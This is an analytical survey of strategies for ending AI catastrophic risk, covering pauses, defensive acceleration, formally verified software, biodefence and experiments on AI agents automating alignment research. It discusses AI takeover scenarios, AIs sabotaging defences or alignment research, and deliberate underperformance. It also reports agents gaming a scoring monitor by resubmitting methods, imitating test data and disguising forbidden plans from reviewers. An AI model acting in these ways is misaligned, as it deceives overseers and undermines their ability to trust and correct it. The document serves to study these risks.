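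The simplest case is a delay of one year. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching now, *p*′ the risk from launching a year later, and *m* the chance of dying from something else during that year. Waiting gives a better chance of survival if (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*′) is greater than 1 − *p*. Carlsmith sets *m* at 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If the risk is now 50%, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.4 percentage points. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%, which raises the required reduction to about 1.3 points.

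Counting future generations can justify a longer wait. For humanity as a whole, *m* is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this at roughly 0.1%. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 40% and halves with each year of safety work. Using his figure for individual deaths, people now alive should wait five years, after which another year would do them more harm than good. Using his figure for humanity as a whole, the wait should be eight years. If the risk fell by only a third of a percentage point a year, people now alive would do better to launch at once, but humanity as a whole would still gain by waiting.

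In these models, a safe superintelligence would remove all the other dangers, which favours launching early. The models also keep those dangers constant during the wait, but in reality weaker AI tools might reduce them by improving medicine, or increase them by making biological weapons easier to build. Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world that cared about future generations would wait for several years. He also thinks advocates of restraint are wrong to demand proof of safety before AI development resumes, because the last small reductions in risk may not be worth the extra delay.

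A delay has risks that the models leave out. Carlsmith worries most that governments would concentrate power to enforce the delay, by merging AI development into one project or relying on one country's military dominance. Democratic countries might also lose a lead to authoritarian ones, which could then use AI to make their power permanent. And if chips and algorithms continued to improve during a pause, AI capability could rise suddenly when the pause ended, leaving society little time to adapt.

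A single long pause is the most vulnerable to that last problem. Carlsmith prefers a system of repeated checks, in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability and regulators adjust the standard as they learn more. For instance, if a secret project were catching up, regulators might let a careful developer proceed at a level of risk they would otherwise reject.

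## Whether defensive tasks can hold off uncontrolled AI

A pause gives people time to make the world harder to destroy, and AI systems could do much of that work as bounded tasks. They could repair insecure software, identify new pathogens, design treatments and search computer networks for AI systems that nobody controls. Other people's dangerous AI would then do less harm, even if nobody had stopped them from building it. (Critch's AI immune system is an ambitious version of this idea.)

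Defensive tasks could pass the first of the four tests without interfering with a rival's laboratory, because that test requires only that other actors be unable to cause a catastrophe. But the defences would have to cover every way of causing one.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it does great harm. Buterin makes an exception for AI, which he considers a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He proposes speeding up the technologies that protect people relative to those that help attackers. He calls this d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.

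He is encouraged by past environmental problems. Earlier technology filled London with smog and damaged the ozone layer, and people then deliberately developed newer technology that repaired the harm. But Londoners breathed filthy air for decades before they cleaned it up, whereas defences against human extinction would have to be in place before the threat arrives.

Buterin insists on decentralisation because whoever runs a central defence may become the danger. His examples, which he gave in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), range from air filters and vaccines to the Starlink satellite network. The idea has since attracted a small movement. Ethereum's developer conference held a d/acc day in 2024, and the start-up programme Entrepreneur First launched a version called def/acc. Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) wrote in *The d/acc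 Ecosystem* that the movement still needed a map of the field, a way to vet projects, and capital.

AI safety researchers objected that this programme might need fifty years when strong AI could be three years away. Buterin (2025), the leading advocate of defence, found this the most compelling objection and responded in *d/acc* with two measures. The first is legal liability for harm, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, giving them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to gain time by cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week, and each permit would cover either all the chips or none.

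### Why good AIs might fail to protect the world

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs could still fail to protect people from bad ones. One reason is that attack can be easier than defence, because a defender has to protect everything that matters while an attacker can choose the weakest point. Some of the weapons, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. A commenter under *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls these a gun that humanity has pointed at its own head, and recommends Byrnes's discussion of them.

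People may also refuse to authorise a strong defence. Suppose an AGI asks for control of a country's power stations so that it can protect them. Its operators may be unable to tell whether it is trustworthy, and refusing would then be sensible even if the AGI were telling the truth.

Defenders also obey rules that attackers ignore. A company's defensive AI cannot lawfully search servers in another country or take over a stranger's computers. An uncontrolled AI can do both, and it can also steal money and hire people under false names. Defenders have some advantages, since they can raise money openly, call the police and ask the owners of threatened equipment for access. But a police force can usually act only on its own territory, and only after someone has broken a law.

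Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three routes that might, all of them extreme:

- People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI.
- They could rely on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction.
- They could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe.

He thinks all of them are unlikely. The second gives up the main safeguard of a task-limited AGI, and the third works only if the first catastrophe leaves enough people alive to build the system.

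Buterin (2025) is more hopeful. *My response to AI 2027* criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the attacker gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

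He adds that the defence does not have to win outright, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing. This deterrent works only if the AI would lose little by waiting. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has much less to lose by attacking.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a rival with an aligned AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared in time. But in his scenario nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone, so no such rival exists. In the discussion below his post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the AIs planning the takeover would also produce all the defensive technology, and could do the important parts badly.

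Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their 50, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a very good one. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. Some employees would see this as evidence of bad intent, but he doubted they could persuade the rest. He granted that the outcome would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and pushed for the defences.

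They also disagreed about how much of a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, and he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a careful company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because an attacker would also need years to roll out physical infrastructure.

Much of this dispute disappears if people finish the defences before the first dangerous system exists. An air filter already installed in a ceiling works no matter who later has the best AI, and the weaker systems that helped design it would have been less able to sabotage it unnoticed. The case for bounded defensive tasks is therefore stronger for work that today's AI can do than for defences that only a superintelligence could invent.

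Buterin wants defenders to "armor the sheep", meaning protect potential victims, rather than hunt down every attacker, since a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo prefers protection where it is possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day. Monitoring for uncontrolled AI is a way of hunting attackers. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could do this monitoring and so make it harder for rogue AIs to operate undetected, but someone would still need the authority to shut down any rogue AIs they found.

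### What a proof of security covers

Software gives defenders their best chance of a lasting advantage, because once they remove a flaw, no attacker can use it again. In the short term, AI that is good at finding flaws helps attackers, who have decades of old code to search. Buterin expects the advantage to shift to defenders once every developer can use such AI to check new code before releasing it.

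Searching for flaws can only show that nobody has found one yet, while a formal proof can rule out whole classes of them. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Researchers proved its security in stages.

1. They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do.
2. They proved that the kernel's code, written in the programming language C, does exactly that. This rules out common errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it.
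3. They proved that the machine code matches the C code, so that users need not trust the software that translates one into the other.
4. They proved that the specification itself implies certain security properties, for example that one program cannot read another's data through the kernel's memory.

A computer checked each proof, but the proofs still depend on the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the model predicts and must not have been tampered with. The code that starts the machine and the code that manages its fast temporary memory must both be correct. The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, according to seL4. If a secret calculation takes slightly longer when a certain digit is 1, an attacker who can time it precisely may learn the digit without reading the memory.

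The proofs also cover only the kernel. A bank could run a badly written payment program on seL4, and the kernel would correctly isolate that program from the others while the program sent money to a thief.

The main obstacle to proving large software systems correct has been labour. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on proofs for roughly 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines, roughly the size of a large modern operating system's core, would take about 69,000 person-years. No government is likely to pay for that. But most of the work requires patience more than new ideas, and a computer can check the result, so it is close to an ideal bounded task for AI.

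Several programmes are trying this. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has spent a decade developing tools that prove the absence of exploitable flaws, and has announced seed funding to get defence contractors to use them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) now also aims its Safeguarded AI programme at secure software, hardware and infrastructure. The software researcher Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, since language models make the difficult proof languages easier to use (reported in Willison, 2025). But AI is also adding unverified code. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and people's ability to check it has not kept up.

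Buterin once supported his optimism with a chart of falling error rates in carefully written code, but the chart is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled it. His later argument relies on proofs instead. In May 2026 he called AI-assisted verification one of the most important future tools of cybersecurity, according to Bankless. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin sees AI-assisted verification as path to safer Ethereum code* reports that he also warned that the proofs may not cover every case. He expects developers to prove the security of a few critical components and leave the rest less certain. That may be enough for a power station's controls, if engineers keep them small and separate.

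### How quickly people repair the flaws AI finds

In August 2025, DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

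Users are much slower to install patches. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches examined known flaws in the devices that connect organisations to the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of them over the year, and the median repair took 32 days. That is about a thousand times as long as the AI systems needed to write a patch. The two times describe different flaws and different stages of the work, but they suggest that even instant patches would leave many organisations exposed for weeks. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs.

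Meanwhile, the attackers' tools improve. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of software task AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.2 months, on tests by the research organisation METR. At that rate, the length grows about sevenfold in a year, and by about a fifth during a 32-day repair. On the institute's own cyber tasks, recent models exceeded the earlier trend.

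This growth helps both sides, so it does not show that attackers are winning. But attackers can use a better model on the day they get it, while a hospital still has to test an update and find a time to restart its machines. AI could help with that testing. Defenders would gain most from using new models on critical software before anyone else has access.

### Filtering, detecting and treating new pathogens

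In biology, defenders can only reduce how far a disease spreads, because nobody can redesign the human body to remove the flaw. Epidemiologists measure spread by R₀, the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defences push this number below 1, the outbreak shrinks.

Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, that tests telling people within hours that they were infected could cut it threefold, and that a general boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), lowering the R₀ of a disease as infectious as measles from about 15 to 0.83. Without the tests it would be 2.5, and without the cleaner air 3.3. For a disease with an R₀ of 3, cleaner air alone would be enough to bring it below 1.

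These are rough guesses that assume everyone adopts the measures. If filters covered only the places where half of all infections happen, they would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The measles-like disease would then stay at about 2.1 even with the other two measures.

Filtration and ultraviolet light work even on a pathogen that nobody has identified. But people have to install them in millions of buildings, and AI can do little to speed that up until it can run the factories and install the equipment itself. Detection needs less equipment, but the usual PCR test finds only genetic sequences that its designers already know. Finding a new pathogen requires broader sequencing of air or waste water samples, and AI could search the results for anything unfamiliar. Detection also helps only if people respond to the warning.

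Treatment comes last because researchers have to identify the pathogen before they can design a drug or vaccine against it. In a story about 2042, Buterin imagines that any modern medical facility could make a new vaccine within weeks. Even that would be too late for people infected in the first few days. Treatments therefore work best when filters and early warnings have already slowed the disease's spread.

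Defenders can also try to stop a pathogen from being made. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-designed variants of known toxins could get past this software. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work as toxins. The update is a good example of bounded defensive work, but it screens only orders placed with companies that use it.

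Buterin concedes that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His measures also do not cover tiny armed drones, which air filters would not stop, or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.

### Why persuasion has no comparable fix

All these defences depend on people wanting them. Buterin says his biological measures work only if the attacker does not control local security forces, cannot hack the defences, and has not convinced everyone that defending themselves is pointless. A persuasive enough AI could get round even the best filters by convincing a government to switch them off.

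He proposes that people get their information from many independent sources and use a personal AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own device. Even an AI less capable than the persuader could warn them about a false claim or a manipulative argument. A Taiwanese app already checks web links and rumours in this way. Getting everyone to use such an AI would take too long, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and the programmers at a few companies.

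Checking whether a link is fraudulent is fairly easy because it either is or isn't, but nobody has a comparable test for manipulation. Engineers can specify that one program must not read another's memory, but no one can specify precisely which ways of changing a person's mind are improper. An AI could mislead a minister using only true statements, by choosing which ones to mention. The minister's own AI would have to judge that selection, and it could mislead the minister in the same way. Developers also cannot patch a person's vulnerability to manipulation as they would patch a flaw in software.

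By 2025, there were reports that conversations with chatbots had fed some users' delusions. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of such delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His example is evidence against the hope that defensive tools will appear on time simply because the technology for them exists. It doesn't show that such tools can't be built, since hardly anyone had tried.

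### Twenty attackers

Suppose 20 actors could each cause a catastrophe with AI, and each has a 2% chance a year of getting through the world's defences. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Defences that halve each actor's chance to 1% lower this to about 18%.

That is a large improvement for one year, but the risk recurs every year. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 98% with the original defences and 87% with the better ones. Halving each actor's yearly chance lengthens the average wait for the first catastrophe from about three years to five and a half. To keep the ten-year risk to 10%, defenders would have to cut each actor's yearly chance to about 0.05%, a fortieth of the original figure.

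| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of a catastrophe within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 40 | 1% | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the number of actors from 20 to ten helps as much as halving each one's chance. If the number doubles to 40 because dangerous AI has become cheaper, that cancels the gain from better defences. The commenter who recommended Byrnes concludes that the only strategies likely to last are keeping AGI from spreading and letting a benevolent actor take over. The arithmetic supports this if attackers keep multiplying or improving. But if defenders could halve each actor's chance every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 55% instead of approaching certainty, and most of it would fall in the first two years.

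Such continued improvement is most plausible in software. Proofs that code meets its specification could more or less end the danger of remote break-ins for a few critical systems, if the specification is right and the hardware is sound. Air filters and early detection could more or less end the danger of ordinary airborne pandemics if people installed them almost everywhere, but they would probably only delay pathogens designed to defeat them. No one yet has a defence that would reliably delay the harm from skilled persuasion.

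An attacker much more intelligent than the defenders could also look for a route that nobody had thought to protect. Strong defences against such a system might delay a catastrophe or make an attempt less attractive, but they would not end the risk while people kept building more capable AI.

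## Experiments on AI systems doing bounded research

Even with strong defences, somebody will have to make the AI itself safe. AI systems can already do some research, and some AI companies have made automating alignment research a main aim of their safety work. Automated alignment research is now the most discussed candidate for a strategically sufficient task. Most of the experiments run on computers that developers already have, so it needs no new factories or laboratory animals, unlike nanotechnology or brain emulation. It also doesn't require the AI to overpower anyone.

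### The case for automating alignment research

Carlsmith considers this the most important way to use AI labour for safety, because he expects AI to speed up capabilities research in any case. A long pause might let human alignment researchers keep up, but he does not want to rely on one because he worries it would be hard to achieve.

AI systems already do parts of this research. They grade other models' answers during training, label what parts of a neural network do, and check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Full automation would require them also to come up with ideas, criticise them, run experiments and interpret the results.

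Some people think AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment without its help. Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to hold a version of this view in which humans must first be enhanced. He thinks such views carry a heavy burden of proof, because acting on them would mean giving up what he calls people's most powerful tool before anyone had seriously tried to use it. He also calls it the most dangerous tool, and accepts that automated alignment research may not work. His argument gives developers a reason to try, but doesn't show whether they could recognise success.

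### Errors that look like results

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines that last problem. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next, and describes three ways the plan could fail. A scheming AI could sabotage the research. People and AI could fail to find a solution, but they would at least know it. The research could also look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody noticed, so that developers released a misaligned system believing it was safe.

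Bowkis and colleagues focus on the unnoticed errors, which can occur even if the AI isn't hostile. They argue that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. For example, researchers may have to decide whether a test that detects lying in today's models would still work on a much smarter one. An AI could give a plausible wrong answer in good faith, and other AI systems with similar training could agree with it. More research of the same kind would then make people more confident in the answer without improving it.

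Deliberately poor work would be harder still to detect, because the AI could choose the errors its reviewers were most likely to miss. It might also do mediocre research without making any errors, and people who didn't know how good the research could be would have little to compare it with. Automatic scoring makes it harder for an AI to underperform in these ways, because developers can compare its score with those of other models or people and train it to do better, but they can do neither when nobody can score the work.

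### Why one discovery might not be enough

The computer scientist Boaz Barak raises a different objection in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He criticises a plan in which developers build an AI expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy AGI. He thinks people should certainly use AI for safety research, but he does not expect there to be an interval in which an AI scientist could finish solving alignment.

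Barak expects AI to improve continuously and unevenly while many companies and countries deploy it. He thinks that by the time anyone has a superhuman safety researcher, society will already depend on AI in places where it could do great harm. He also doubts there is one brilliant idea for the researcher to find. He compares AI safety to computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of protection and on equipment that people have to install beforehand. A new method of finding software flaws is little use if nobody can send out fixes. Even a known weakness can take decades to remove. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a hashing method, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

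Barak would therefore spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety at all times, rather than use AI for safety first and for everything else afterwards. This is a strong objection to waiting for a single discovery, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's view, because Carlsmith expects safety to come from many contributions and wants governments or companies to create the missing interval by holding back in the sweet spot. Still, if Barak is right that installing safety measures takes a great deal of ordinary work, even excellent research done during a pause would not protect people until that work was done.

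### Training away known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on alignment research that a computer can score. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where Kirchner works. The experiment covered ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, the agents had to find a way to train it out of a small open model.

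1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The approved method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
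5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could all see the scores and build on each other's methods.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would score 20% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. If it closed none of the gap on the third, its overall score would be zero.

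For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. It also appeared in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents reduced the faults without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, they closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

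Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the winner would still typically score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent costs about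 $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

Most of the methods were variations on known ones. On power seeking, for example, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The work is useful, but it is mainly a fast search through established ideas.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 before it had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri test of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Of these experiments, this one came closest to the goal of automated alignment research, because a weaker AI improved the behaviour of a stronger one. But it covered only faults that people had already identified, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training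 on other tasks.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten built training data that imitated the tests, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some did more than one of these. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The result is therefore weak evidence about an AI that wanted the research to fail.

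Searching this way also requires a benchmark. If a fault first appears in a more capable model, nobody will have written a test for it. Other faults may appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Open questions without a score

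Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the AI's papers, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The AI cannot look up an unpublished answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

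For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional GPU credit, and internet access. It surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a complete paper. It did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

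But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting and noticed that the agents had started with hypotheses much like their own. The agents then abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

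The agents also consulted AI reviewers, who found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not rethink the experiments. These results somewhat support Christiano's view that judging research is easier than doing it. But because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

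Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better, so these rejections don't show a lasting limit. Still, the model that beat human ideas in one experiment failed badly in the other, which suggests its success depended heavily on having a score to improve.

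The experiments revealed no significant attempts by the agents to misrepresent results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. They therefore did poor work without any apparent wish to deceive. Experts who had studied the same questions could recognise the poor work, but a developer using AI to answer a new alignment question would have no such experts to ask.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

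Mathematics is the clearest case where checking takes little effort. A person may need months to follow a difficult proof, but once someone has written it in Lean, a computer can check every step.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of how often AI can solve significant open problems. It uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose as important, difficult and unsolved. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a complete Lean proof that the statement was true or false. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

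Astra brought its total to five solved problems in less systematic attempts with larger budgets. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but with failures included, the total was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. With a proof checker, people can tolerate that many failures because they never have to read them.

Without a reliable reviewer, accepted results could easily include more false ones than true ones. Suppose that AI agents solve 3% of the problems they attempt but claim to have solved all of them. A reviewer who accepts every true result and catches 90% of the false ones will accept more than three false results for each true one. Even a reviewer who catches 99% will accept about one false result for every three true ones. A developer who took safety advice from such a system would be relying heavily on the reviewer.

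OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 put outside mathematicians in roughly this position. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the company published results in 372 groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

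Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about half of the work was released without full verification. The two figures may not count quite the same things, but by either figure, checking a large part of the release depended on people reading it.

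Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. One of the three contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its faulty construction. Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an error spread this way in automated alignment research, later systems might be built on the faulty results before anyone noticed.

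Outsiders have confirmed only part of the rest. All 68 of Epoch's problems were open in August, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, many through OpenAI's release (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

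Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. A correct proof that nobody understands may still settle a mathematical question, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a new kind of AI.

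A formal check also has a narrow scope. In August, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra, all with complete Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Scientific American reported that experts then complained that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit. Lean had checked the logic correctly, but it could not check whether the ideas were new.

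Translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. Epoch reports that an AI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because nobody had yet translated an older result that it used. But OpenAI said that its model needed 88 hours to find a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and only 17 more to formalise and verify it (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). If formal proofs keep getting easier to write, more of mathematics will be easy to check by machine. This will help alignment research only where someone can state the safety question as a theorem.

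### Long chains of small steps

A large research project could also fail simply because it has so many steps. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analysed this in 2025 using METR's tests of AI agents, which measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. Ord found that the results fitted fairly well with a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, so its success rate has a half-life. If the agent completes half of all tasks that last *h* hours, it completes a fraction 2^(−*t*/*h*) of those that last *t* hours.

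For an agent with a half-life of ten hours, a twenty-hour task would succeed a quarter of the time and a hundred-hour task about once in a thousand. The model also implies that an agent is highly reliable only on short tasks. The same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. A developer who needs very reliable work would therefore have to divide the work into small pieces or check it along the way.

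Ord presented this as a suggestive pattern, not a law. The tests were mostly software tasks that a computer could score. People's success rate fell more slowly on the longer tasks than the half-life model predicts, perhaps because they were better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. An AI that learned to do this would also do better on longer tasks than the half-life model predicts.

Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi without a mistake by dividing the work into single moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They used 20 discs, for which the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. For each move, the system discarded answers that showed signs of confusion and kept sampling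 until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

Voting works so well because the system accepts a wrong answer only if it comes up repeatedly. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, all wrong answers agree, and an answer wins when it leads by *k* votes. The wrong answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*). If *p* is 99% and *k* is 3, that probability is about one in a million, and the system would finish the puzzle about a third of the time. If *k* is 4, it would finish about 99% of the time. Without voting, it would have practically no chance of finishing.

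The calculation assumes that errors on separate votes are independent and that the right answer is more common than the wrong one. If a model consistently misunderstands a certain position, more votes will only confirm its mistake. The puzzle was also unusually easy to divide, because the models received a rule for choosing each move and could apply it a million times without having to work out what to do. An alignment project has no such rule. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed hundreds of engineering steps but failed because they had chosen the wrong experiments. Voting on each step would not have corrected that choice.

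### Which tasks have a cheap check

In these experiments, AI systems did well when they could try something, get a reliable score within minutes or hours, and try again. They did much worse when only an expert could judge the result. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar distinction after Astra's ten results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that he praised the achievement but pointed out that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice, unlike cancer research or military strategy.

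Several tasks that might help end the acute risk period have a cheap check for at least part of the work.

| Task | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that critical software is secure | A proof checker | Whether the specification and the assumptions about hardware are right |
| Repairing a known software flaw | Repeating the attack and running the program's usual tests | Other flaws, and whether users install the repair |
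| Reducing a known fault in an AI model | Benchmarks that the researcher has not seen | Faults that nobody has measured |
| Predicting the faults of a more capable model | None until the model exists | Whether people will notice those faults in time |
| Judging whether that model is safe to use | None | Whether it behaves the same when it has real power |
| Choosing a strategy for ending the risk | None | How other developers and governments will respond |

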